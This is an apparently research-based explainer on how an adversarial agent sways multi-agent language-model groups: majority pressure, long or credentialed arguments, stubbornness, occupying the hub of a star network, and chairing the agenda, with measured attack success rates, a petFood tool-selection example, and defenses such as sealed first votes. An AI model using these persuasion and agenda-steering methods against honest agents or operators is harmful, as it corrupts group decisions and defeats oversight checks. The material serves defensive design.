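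These numbers are at best a hint that newer models remain open to this kind of influence, because the work is a preprint by a single author and some of its results are hard to believe. Two agents that made matching false claims did less harm than one agent alone, leaving accuracy at 90.3%. In most of the reported conditions, the measure of false confidence is also almost exactly 3.6 times the rate at which agents adopted false claims, which would rarely happen if the two were measured separately.

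### Why honest agents give way

An honest agent might change its vote because most of the others disagree with it, because one of them sounds like an expert, because one message is longer than the rest, or because the argument is good. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, hiding the vote count would help keep agents from deferring to a majority, but it wouldn't keep them from believing a convincing falsehood.

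Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied these causes separately in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. In their experiments, a representative agent reads one message from each of five peers and then decides alone. The representative is a kind of aggregator, but the design also shows how an honest agent reacts to what others tell it. The adversarial peers all argue for the same wrong answer, and the representative's accuracy measures the harm.

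To test deference to a majority, Ko and colleagues replaced honest peers with adversaries one at a time and limited the reasons to one sentence by default. The table gives the representative's accuracy. The first row covers hard questions on science, engineering and mathematics, and the other two cover short stories about gender that state the answer.

| Representative and task | Alone | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
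|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 46.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o, answer in the text | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | 49.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), answer in the text | 83.4% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 27.3% | 19.7% |

One adversary usually did little harm. On the hard questions, GPT-4o did slightly better with two adversaries among its five advisers than alone. Accuracy fell sharply once the adversaries were in the majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, a newer kind of model that reasons at length before answering, showed the same pattern. On questions about race where the story didn't contain enough information to answer, it was right 98.6% of the time with two adversaries and 66.8% with three.

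Blind conformity may not fully explain this. The representative's instructions told it to decide on the basis of the other agents' responses and to combine their views into one conclusion, so some of the deference was obedience. Each added adversary also replaced an honest peer, which left the representative with one fewer good reason to consider. And following three advisers out of five is often sensible when the advisers are usually right. Cases where the representative had to explain its answer provide better evidence of blind conformity. In one, the story made it plain that a man had started a fight, but a Qwen2.5 representative answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the majority of the responses pointed that way.

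When agents defer to the majority during discussion, the winning margin can become misleading even if the winner doesn't change. Suppose two honest agents prefer A, two prefer D, and the adversary supports D. In a plain vote, D would win 3–2, a margin narrow enough to prompt a review. If the agents discuss first and every honest agent follows the majority it can see, both supporters of A switch and D wins 5–0. The check that replaces each ballot in turn then finds nothing wrong, but the wide margin no longer shows that the answer is reliable.

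The evidence on apparent expertise comes from runs in which Ko and colleagues kept the number of adversaries fixed and changed the model that wrote the adversary's message. The representative wasn't told which model had written what, so it could judge only by the text. One task was to decide whether a request needed an outside tool. A small Qwen2.5 model was right 57.8% of the time when its one adversary ran the same model, 50.7% when the adversary ran GPT-4o and 48.1% when it ran Gemma 3. A Qwen2.5 model twice the size scored between 55.7% and 57.6% whichever model argued against it. A more capable adversary can therefore make a weak agent considerably less accurate. Unlike the comparison by Amayuelas and colleagues, this one separates the persuader's skill from the listener's resistance.

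Ko and colleagues had three adversaries stress their credentials, present formal logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the smaller Qwen2.5 model easier to mislead, and it sometimes did slightly better. The larger model lost accuracy on academic questions, mainly when the adversaries claimed credentials or used logic. All three styles reduced its accuracy on stories that lacked the needed information, by up to 7 points, but none did so on stories that stated the answer.

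Tests of confidence have been less careful. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) had one model argue calmly for a true answer and another argue confidently and emotionally for a false one, with a third model as judge. All three models came from the same family and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025), the judge often chose the false answer. Because the two arguments differed in both confidence and emotion, this comparison can't show which one misled the judge.

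Ko and colleagues also lengthened a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. On stories that stated the answer, the larger Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% for stories about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% for stories about race. The longer argument did more harm on these stories than the one-sentence argument had. On the academic questions, the same model lost less than 2 points. Longer messages also hold more arguments, so the added content may explain part of the effect. A limit on message length would address both length and content with little downside.

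Ko and colleagues shuffled the order of the messages, so their results don't depend on who spoke last. Order can matter, though. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader tries to solve a problem with a misleading adviser. The number, order and names of the agents all had a major influence on whether the leader rejected the wrong answer.

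*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) provides the clearest sign that agents respond to argument as well as to how many agents hold a view. It found that models which reason at length keep to their initial beliefs much more firmly than other models do, and become far more persuasive when they show their reasoning to the other agents. The comparison holds the model fixed and changes only whether others can read its reasoning, so neither a majority nor a better model explains the gain. Reasoning models are probably harder to mislead, but the visible reasoning that helps an honest agent correct the others would also help an adversary mislead them.

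### When one member never changes its mind

An agent can have this kind of influence without instructions from an adversary. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models examine pictures of plants and discuss the diagnosis. The researchers counted how often an agent that changed its verdict cited another agent's reasoning as the cause. Grok-4.20-Fast was cited in 446 of 1,500 changes, although it was among the least accurate of the three. It revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. Qwen-VL made 1,206 of the changes and was cited in 155.

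Raw counts like these exaggerate some differences, because an agent can persuade only a colleague that disagrees with it, and an agent's own account of why it changed its mind may be wrong. Still, the counts fit the earlier point that a stubborn agent can sway a group whether or not it's right. (How fast this happens depends on who hears whom.)

Honest agents are even easier to sway when a question has no right answer, because they have no facts to support their position. Ko and colleagues note that earlier research, including work on social conventions by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, found that agents tend to adopt the majority's view or the group's norms on subjective questions. If the agents are choosing between four safe patches, an adversary that never gives way can present its preference as the group's settled practice, and the honest agents can't run a test to prove it wrong.

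### Procedures that keep some of the benefit

The most useful precaution is to collect a sealed first vote, in which every agent commits to an answer before seeing any other agent's. In the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, the agents did answer alone at first, but this gave no protection because only their last answers counted. Deciding by the first answers would have prevented the losses of four of the five models. It would also have given up any real correction that discussion brought, such as the GPT-4o groups' gain on legal questions.

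An operator can keep the votes from both before and after discussion. Discussion mattered only if the winner changed. In that case, an agent's argument changed it, and the record shows which agents switched their votes. A person or a test can then examine that argument before the patch is applied. Keeping the first vote also preserves the original margin, which discussion may hide. This adds almost no work when agents already answer before they debate.

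The sealed vote can also determine whether the agents hold a discussion. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, the agents post their initial answers and debate only if agreement falls below a threshold such as 80%. At that threshold, a 4–1 vote among five agents would stand without debate.

In the example with patches A and D, five honest agents would reach that threshold about 74% of the time and debate in the remaining 26%. Replacing one of them with an adversary raises the share of debates to 56%, because its dissent turns many 4–1 votes into 3–2 votes. In 41% of all cases, A leads 3–2 and a debate can only make it lose. In another 15%, D leads 3–2 and a debate might change the result to A. Discussing these close votes therefore helps only if honest agents overturn D's leads at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which the adversary overturns A's. The gate still prevents a debate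 in the 41% of cases in which all four honest agents choose A, but it also leaves a few strong but wrong majorities (under 3% of cases) unchallenged.

The evidence for hiding identities is weaker. The engineering study found that the agents' names affected the result, which suggests replacing names and job titles with neutral labels. However, Ko and colleagues used numbered labels in random order, and the smaller Qwen2.5 model was still more easily misled by a more capable adversary. With neutral labels, an agent can still claim authority in the text of its message, and the others can't give more credit to a colleague who does know the subject. The operator should keep the true identities in a private record and have the program accept only one message per agent in each round. Otherwise, a single agent could pose as several supporters of the same view.

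A ballot can list solutions without the arguments for them. In the voting procedure used by Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent must first reduce its response to a bare solution, without explanations or statements of agreement. The agents then choose from a numbered list of these solutions. This keeps a long argument from dominating the ballot, though agents that have already read the argument may still remember it. The procedure's instructions list the solutions in agent order, so an operator who wants to hide authorship would need to shuffle them.

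The evidence for limiting the number of rounds is stronger. In the GPT-3.5 groups, the vote's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 56% to 43% after one exchange and to 26% after the second. For GPT-4o, the first exchange brought 6.5 of the 8.8 points gained on the legal questions and the whole gain on misconceptions. Stopping after one exchange would have kept most of the benefit in the groups that discussion helped and avoided more than half of the loss in the GPT-3.5 groups. But even one exchange can be too many. The Llama 3 groups fell from 44% to 27% on general knowledge after the first. A tight limit is also a disadvantage on problems where an honest agent needs time to check a claim and report back.

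The remaining precaution is to let an agent change its vote only if it gives a reason that someone else can check. For a patch, that could be an input on which the program fails, a test that reproduces the security hole, or a line of code that contradicts a colleague's claim. A program can run the test before it accepts the new vote. Saying that most agents favour D wouldn't qualify, and neither would claiming long experience with security. The evidence for this rule is indirect, because none of the experiments with an arguing adversary tested it. Choi and colleagues did find that debate improved when they biased changes of belief towards correction, and requiring a checkable reason is one way to do that.

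The rule also has gaps that an adversary could use. Patch D passes every test the agents can see, so an honest agent that suspects a hole may not be able to prove it in time. The rule would then block a justified change. The adversary may also find a real but trivial failure in patch A and use it to argue for abandoning A, so the check should cover whether the failure matters to the decision as well as whether it occurs. When the agents are choosing between preferences, there may be nothing to check, and a sealed vote without discussion is safer.

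## Deciding which agents hear which others

If the agents will discuss, the operator also has to decide who receives whose messages, a pattern called the group's topology. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's messages. In a star, one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, who hear only the hub. A root agent that hands out work and collects the results forms a star, so many working systems have this shape even if nobody considered its security.

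An adversary can spread its arguments over the same links that honest agents use to correct each other. To work out which network topologies favour the adversary, researchers have borrowed mathematical models of how opinions spread in human groups.

### Opinions as weighted averages

The simplest model comes from Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to patch D being the right choice. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, which may include its own:

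x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. An agent's weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that a group following this rule always ends in agreement if every agent can reach every other, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight. The agreed value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which central agents count for more.

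An agent at the center of a network can have much more influence than the others. Abedini and colleagues calculate the weights for a star, in which the other agents are connected only to a central hub. If all the agents hold on to their current opinions equally strongly, the hub's starting opinion makes up half of the final consensus, however many agents surround it. In a group of five whose hub listens to everyone equally, the hub has a weight of 50% and each of the others 12.5%, so even an honest hub has four times the influence of any other agent. In a fully connected group of five with equal weights, each agent has 20%.

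DeGroot's agents have no lasting attachment to what they first thought. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added one. The weighted mix of opinions that Abedini and colleagues use, mentioned earlier, is a version of this model:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) × [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- b_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t. With four patches to choose from, it is a list of four probabilities.
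- s_i is the agent's starting opinion, which never changes.
- γ_i (gamma) is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it gives to its starting opinion.
- α_i (alpha) determines how the agent divides the remaining weight. A share α_i goes to its current opinion and the rest to its peers.
- w_ij is the share of agent i's attention to its peers that goes to agent j.

For example, an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 gives 20% of the weight to its starting opinion, 40% to its current opinion and 40% to its peers. If γ is 0, the equation reduces to DeGroot's.

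### Why an agent that never moves can win

Suppose four honest agents are certain that A is the right patch, so each gives D a probability of 0. The adversary gives D a probability of 1 and never changes it. The group is fully connected, each agent gives equal weight to its four peers, and the honest agents have γ = 0 and α = 0.5.

In the first round, half of each honest agent's new opinion comes from its peers, and a quarter of that half comes from the adversary, so each honest agent moves to 0.125. In every later round, the honest agents close another eighth of the remaining gap. After ten rounds they give D a probability of 74%, and they approach certainty if the discussion continues.

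An honest agent's first view survives only in the group's current opinions, and the adversary dilutes those a little more every round while its own opinion stays the same. Abedini and colleagues show that this happens in any connected group whose other members have no attachment to their starting opinions. The adversary doesn't need to be especially convincing or widely heard, though the process takes longer if its peers pay it little attention or are slow to change their minds.

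How long the adversary takes depends on where it sits. As the hub of a five-agent star, it closes half of the gap each round and has won almost completely after ten. At the edge, it has to persuade the hub first, and after ten rounds the honest agents give D only 48% on average. Limiting the number of rounds would therefore help protect against an adversary at the edge, but would do very little against one at the hub.

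But with some attachment (γ = 0.2) and everything else the same, the honest agents in the fully connected group never get past one third. The pull back towards A in each round grows as they move away from it, until it balances the adversary's pull.

Abedini and colleagues combine γ and α into a single number, written ψ (psi), which is the agent's susceptibility:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

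An agent's final opinion is (1 − ψ) times its starting opinion plus ψ times the final opinion of the peers it hears. In the example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers ψ from 0.67 to 0.5. But if γ is 0, ψ is 1 whatever α is. Telling agents to change their minds slowly therefore protects them in the long run only if they also keep some attachment to their first answer.

### The adversary's share of the final opinion

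With some attachment, the group's final average opinion is a weighted average of the members' starting opinions. The adversary's weight in it, r, measures how far it has pulled the group. For N agents with one adversary that never moves, honest agents of susceptibility ψ, and a share w of attention going to the adversary, Abedini and colleagues derive three formulas:

- Adversary as hub: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N
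- Adversary in a fully connected group: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψw / (N × (1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- Adversary at the edge of a star: r = 1/N + ψw(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N × (1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

The 1/N in each formula is the adversary's own opinion, which counts in the average like any other. The rest is its influence on the other agents. A hub's influence doesn't depend on w, because the agents around it listen to nobody else. In a fully connected group, the adversary competes for attention, but it also benefits when honest agents it has partly convinced repeat its view to one another. An adversary at the edge can reach the other agents only by first influencing the hub, so susceptibility applies twice.

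The table applies the formulas to six agents who divide their attention equally, so the adversary gets 0.2 of an agent's attention wherever it has to compete for it. A member with no influence on the others would have a share of 0.17.

| Adversary's position | Working for ψ = 0.5 | Share at ψ = 0.5 | Share at ψ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1/6 + 2.5/6 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Fully connected group | 1/6 + 0.5/3.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
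| Edge of a star | 1/6 + 0.3/4.8 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Abedini and colleagues treat a share above one half as a takeover. In a fully connected group, the adversary reaches it if

w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ).

In a group of six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5, the adversary would need two thirds of the other agents' attention to take over. At a susceptibility of 0.8, it needs only 17%, less than the 20% it gets if everyone listens equally. An adversary at the hub takes over once susceptibility exceeds 0.4. An adversary at the edge can't take over at a susceptibility of 0.5, even with the hub's full attention, but at 0.8 it can with 35% of the hub's attention.

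The adversary can lose a vote even when the group's average share for D is above one half. In the fully connected group at a susceptibility of 0.8, honest agents that began certain of A end up giving D 44%. If each agent then votes for the patch it thinks more likely to be right, A wins five votes to one. The average passes one half only because it includes the adversary's own certainty. Averaging final scores is therefore riskier than counting votes when honest agents lean only slightly towards the right answer. The honest agents would switch to D once their susceptibility passed 0.83, or sooner if they had started with doubts about A.

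### How language models behaved

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions among four, six or eight agents, one of them an adversary. They used six language models and 100 questions from each of two datasets. One dataset tests everyday reasoning, and in the other, agents choose a software tool for a user's request, knowing only the tools' names. The researchers told the adversary to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. In every round, each agent reported its probability for each of five options. The agents never saw the model's equations, which the researchers fitted to these probabilities afterwards.

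The equations fit the data closely, with an R squared (1 is a perfect fit) of 0.85 to 0.98 across the language models and datasets. When the researchers fitted the equations only to rounds through the seventh and predicted the last three, R squared ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. However, opinions usually settled before the tenth round, so a forecast of no further change might have done almost as well.

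The attack results are a more useful test of the theory because they show whether the adversary's position matters as the formulas predict. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents' answers that began correct and were wrong after ten rounds. It covers only questions that all the honest agents got right at the end of a discussion without an adversary. The table gives the rates for groups of six, averaged over the two datasets and four sets of instructions to the honest agents.

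| Model running the agents | Adversary as hub | Fully connected | Adversary at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| Average | 65% | 33% | 24% |

The order is the same for every model and matches the theory. Without an adversary, about 4% of answers went wrong on average. These errors presumably came from repeat runs, since the measure excludes questions that honest agents got wrong without an adversary. The choice of model matters about as much as the topology. In a fully connected group, the rate ranges from 9% to 67% depending on the model.

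The averages resemble the shares in the earlier table (0.58, 0.31 and 0.23) only by coincidence. The shares depend on a susceptibility of 0.5, which is an example value and not an estimate for these models. A share also describes how far the average opinion, including the adversary's, moves, while the attack success rate counts honest agents that changed from a right answer to a wrong one. In the fully connected example with a share of 0.31, honest agents that started out certain would assign only 17% to the wrong answer, and none would change its vote. The formulas are useful for comparing topologies, but not for predicting how often an attack will succeed.

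Abedini and colleagues conclude that stars have a smaller safety margin than fully connected groups, which is true if the adversary can become the hub. If the adversary is equally likely to be any of the six agents, the average rate in a star is about 31% (one sixth of 65% plus five sixths of 24%), slightly below the 33% for a fully connected group. By the same calculation, the star is still worse for the two OpenAI models and clearly better for Gemini. A star therefore makes most sense when the operator has good reason to trust the hub, since an adversary in an open group would try to become the hub.

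In one discussion, the adversary was at the edge of a star network. A user wanted to send a text message, and the right tool was called SMS_v2. All five honest agents, which ran Gemini 3 Flash, chose it at first. The adversary argued for a tool called petFood, claiming that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the system's internal name for the messaging tool. The hub changed its answer after one exchange, and by the second the whole group had agreed on petFood, which remained its answer. The agents were misled partly because they had only the tools' names to go on. A group repairing code could check some claims of this kind by running its patches.

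### Adding agents or making them harder to persuade

In the model, adding honest agents helps much more when the adversary isn't the hub. At a susceptibility of 0.5 with equal attention, going from four agents to eight lowers the adversary's share from 0.44 to 0.23 in a fully connected group and from 0.35 to 0.17 at the edge, but only from 0.63 to 0.56 at the hub. Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the group size with five of the models. Larger groups generally resisted better, but adding agents didn't offset the influence of a hostile hub.

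These calculations assume that the adversary gets less attention as the group grows, but an adversary that writes longer or more forceful messages than the other agents may not lose attention this way. If it always holds 20% of everyone's attention, its share in a fully connected group with a susceptibility of 0.5 never falls below 17%, however many agents join. At a susceptibility of 0.8, an adversary with more than a quarter of everyone's attention takes over a fully connected group of any size. The limits on messages suggested earlier would also help keep attention even.

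The researchers also changed how readily the honest agents gave way. One set of instructions told them to shift most of the way towards any peer that offered a reason. Another told them to change only if a peer revealed something they had missed. With the second set, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 51% for a hub, from 38% to 27% in fully connected groups and from 31% to 17% at the edge. (The caption to these results labels the trait stubbornness, but the instructions and the numbers make sense only if it is agreeableness.)

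The equation doesn't predict one exception. In fully connected groups, less agreeable agents gave up correct answers more often than agreeable ones did, in about 16% of cases compared with 3% for GPT-5 mini, and about 14% compared with 5% for GPT-OSS. This is probably because the agreeable agents' instructions told them to shift even further when several peers agreed. Four peers with the right answer could then keep an agent from abandoning it, whereas an agent that judged each argument separately had only its own judgement to rely on. In a star with a hostile hub, agreeable agents lose this protection because they can't hear those peers.

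Telling honest agents to argue more persuasively also helped, lowering the average rate from 69% to 61% against a hub and from 37% to 28% in fully connected groups. The improvement against a hub is odd because the agents at the edge hear only the hub, which never changes its answer, so in theory their arguments affect no one. Telling an agent to argue well probably also makes it defend its own answer harder, so operators can't assume that an instruction changes only the trait it describes.

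Stubbornness also makes agents resist correct arguments. In the model, an honest agent that starts out wrong keeps a fraction 1 − ψ of its error, where ψ is its susceptibility, even if every peer is right. It keeps half of the error at a susceptibility of 0.5 and four fifths at 0.2. The strictest instructions in the study tell an agent to shift its probabilities by at most 2–5%, even when a peer proves its answer impossible. So an honest agent that first chose D would keep supporting it after a peer demonstrated the security hole.

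A stubborn group may also fail to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer combining moderate stubbornness with giving less weight to agents with poor records. An operator without such records could tell agents to change their answers only when a peer identifies a specific flaw. That seems a better default than telling them to give way easily or hardly ever.

### When starting opinions don't predict the result

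Other studies have found that averaging describes language models poorly. Yazici and colleagues had twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually came close to agreement, but not on the value DeGroot's model predicts. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's model predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

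Adding stubbornness, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model does, wouldn't solve this problem, because the result is still a weighted average of starting opinions. One likely reason that model fit so well for Abedini and colleagues is that their honest agents started from their own answers, so a pull towards the starting opinion would look the same as a pull towards what the language model tends to believe anyway. Yazici and colleagues assigned the starting opinions by instruction, so those opinions could differ from what the language model tends to believe.

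Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measured this second pull separately in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They also assigned the agents' starting positions, and added to the equation a fixed opinion that all the agents drift towards. This opinion depends on the model and the topic. Adding it reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The result held across three families of models and several kinds of network.

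If this explanation is right, simple averaging should work better on a topic about which the model has no opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a topic, a fictional person named Noah. Five agents running the same model discussed him for 20 rounds. DeGroot's equation matched the DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.0087. The error for Mistral Large was 1.10, so the lack of a prior opinion isn't enough to make averaging accurate. The instructions also told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to asking them to average.

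He and colleagues estimated susceptibilities of 0.82 to 0.98, but they counted an agent's attention to its own current opinion as part of its susceptibility. Under the definition used here, their average estimates are roughly 0.77 to 0.97. In a fully connected group of five with equal attention, the adversary's share passes one half at a susceptibility of 0.71, so all five models they tested would be above the threshold. Agents in a repair group have evidence about the patches and would probably be harder to move than agents discussing a made-up person.

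An operator should therefore consider the chosen model's biases as well as which agents talk to each other. If the model already tends to overlook the kind of hole in D, the adversary is pushing the group in a direction it might have gone anyway. If the model tends to notice such holes, the adversary has to overcome that tendency, which the share formulas leave out.

### Does the topology matter at all?

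Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes further and argues that the topology hardly affects where a group ends up. He tested eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, in 73,080 controlled exchanges. In each exchange, the model started with a stated confidence in a claim, read one message giving a peer's confidence, and then reported its own again.

Averaging requires the new opinion to lie between the old one and the peer's. Depending on the model, the new opinion fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of exchanges. Some of this was drift that occurred even without a peer's message, but 4% to 38% of updates still broke the rule after Dhayalkar allowed for that. When the two opinions were far apart, the agent moved away from its peer in 5% to 24% of cases, which no set of positive weights can reproduce. Two agents that are 60% and 70% sure of something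 can both end up 90% sure, which is impossible in the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models.

Dhayalkar then put twelve agents, none of them adversarial, in fully connected groups, rings, stars and small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long. Average final confidence in false claims differed by at most 0.11 between networks running the same model, but by up to 0.82 between models. Groups running the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended 73% confident in false claims, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1.

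He also simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using rules fitted to the measured exchanges. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Agents that never changed their minds moved the average by at most 0.15, even when they made up 10% of the group. Instead, they stopped the others from agreeing. With one version of Qwen2.5, the share of simulations that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17%.

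These results seem to contradict Abedini and colleagues mostly because the two studies measured different things. Dhayalkar compared whole networks by how well connected they were, not by where an adversary sat in them. None of his experiments put an agent that never changes its view at the hub of a star network, which is where Abedini and colleagues found the greatest danger. His stubborn agents also held the true position and stated a confidence level instead of arguing and answering objections. His results are good evidence that rewiring an honest group won't correct a model's own errors, but they don't show that it is safe to put an untrusted agent at the hub.

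Topology may still control how quickly a group agrees, even if it doesn't determine what the group agrees on. Yazici and colleagues found that disagreement halved at close to the rate DeGroot's model predicts from the network and the weights, and that better-connected groups converged faster. If an operator limits discussion to two or three rounds, a sparsely connected group may therefore vote before an argument has reached everyone. Sparse connections slow an adversary at the edge of the network, but also an honest agent that has found the flaw in D.

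### What fixed weights leave out

The share formulas assume that each agent gives its peers the same weight throughout. Abedini and colleagues' results suggest that the weights change between rounds, since re-estimating them after each round improved the predictions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on the same equation and lets the weights depend on the question. An agent that dominates questions about security might then have little influence on questions about speed, so a test that used only speed questions could miss its dominance.

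Wording can change the weights too. In Dhayalkar's simulations with the larger Qwen2.5 model, agents with the same networks and starting opinions ended with an average confidence of 0.76 when they stated their views neutrally and 0.48 when they stated them assertively. The effect varied between models, so an operator could not make every group safer by requiring a single style of message.

Opinions may also change more abruptly than the equation predicts. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compared political groups simulated with language models to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. On nuclear energy, two groups moved towards neutrality, as the equation predicted, but the shift was sharp rather than gradual. The switch to petFood was similarly abrupt. An operator watching for slow drift might see no warning before the group changes its answer.

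The evidence on adversaries also comes from small groups choosing among fixed options. Agents that repair software can propose a fifth patch, merge two patches, or agree that patch D is best for incompatible reasons, and a list of probabilities captures little of that. Abedini and colleagues tested only stars and fully connected groups against an adversary, so it is still unclear how well rings or separate subgroups would resist one. The results for the six models differ too much for one model's rate to predict another's, so before relying on any of these patterns, an operator could run the same set of past patches with the adversary at each position in turn.

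## Limiting the agent that sets the agenda or writes the summary

The chair is the agent that decides which options the group votes on and in what order. Unlike a hub, which needs discussion to gain influence, a chair can steer the result even if the agents discuss nothing and vote honestly.

### How the order of votes can decide the winner

In the earlier voting cycle, three agents rank three safe patches A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so each patch loses to one rival by 2 votes to 1. The chair first puts two patches to a vote, then pits the winner against the third.

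| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whichever patch the chair saves for the second vote wins. A genuine majority decides each vote, so someone checking only the ballots would see no sign of manipulation.

With a fourth patch, D, the chair can make the group choose a patch that every agent likes less than another option. If D is directly below A in each ranking, the ballots become A, D, B, C; B, C, A, D; and C, A, D, B. The chair first pairs A with C, and C wins. B then beats C, and D beats B, so the group chooses D although all three agents prefer A.

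The chair can change the winner by reordering the votes only if the group's majority preferences form a cycle. If one patch beats every rival in a two-way vote, it wins in any order, because it can't lose once it enters. Five agents that ranked four patches at random would produce such a patch about 86% of the time, and honest agents that look at the same evidence should do so more often. If each agent submits one ranked ballot, a program can compare all six pairs, so the chair has no order to choose.

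A chair has more power when it can keep proposing new options. Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem covers voters who judge options on at least two scales, such as a program's time limit and its memory limit, and who prefer options closer to their ideal combination. A chair can lead these voters from any combination to any other through a series of majority votes, even to one far from what any of them wants, unless some combination can't lose a majority vote. Such a combination exists only if the voters' ideals balance around it with unusual symmetry.

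The theorem assumes that voters choose honestly at each step without looking ahead. To use it, the chair must also know their preferences and be free to hold as many votes as it likes. If the options lie on a single scale, the median voter's ideal beats every other option, and the chair can't lead the group away from it. An operator can remove most of the chair's power by closing the list of options before the first vote and limiting the number of votes.

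*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes the real decision that led Charles Plott and Michael Levine to the subject. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote in a single meeting. Preliminary meetings had left a few hundred possible fleets, and the members disagreed strongly about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They conclude that "within a range of circumstances" controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision, but add that the boundaries of that range are unknown. The club's situation favored an agenda setter because members could not have compared hundreds of fleets two at a time in one meeting.

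Groups often narrow down a long list of alternatives before voting, and *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) points out that the chairman sometimes does this. This may be the greater danger in a repair group, because an agent that cuts forty candidate patches to four can leave out A even without a cycle.

Human groups have been poor at resisting agenda control. *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob) shows that a designer who controls the subcommittees, chairs and voting rules can move decisions towards their own preferences while the participants think the process is fair. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy), chairs ordered a series of proposals in their own favour, and the other members punished them only weakly. AI agents may react differently, but an operator shouldn't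 count on them to notice or resist a biased chair.

### How order and wording affect language models

A chair can also exploit the order of the options, because language models sometimes choose differently when it changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by putting the correct answer to every question in a large multiple-choice test first, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

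| Model | Answers directly | Answers directly after five examples | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect for most models, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost none. The effect was often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. The example questions also mattered, so a chair that writes the instructions could bias a vote through the examples it includes. The test questions all have a right answer, and order may matter more when agents have little reason to prefer one option.

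Long lists seem to make the problem worse. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave openly available models between 5 and 160 candidates. As the list grew, the models picked early candidates more often, and a correct answer near the end was less likely to displace a wrong one the model already favoured. A chair with dozens of patches to present could therefore help D by listing it early and A late.

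*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed little position bias, and less than humans, when choosing from randomly ordered titles. But social influence significantly shifted every model's choices, even though each agent saw the titles in random order. So shuffling a ballot won't help much if the chair also shows a running vote count.

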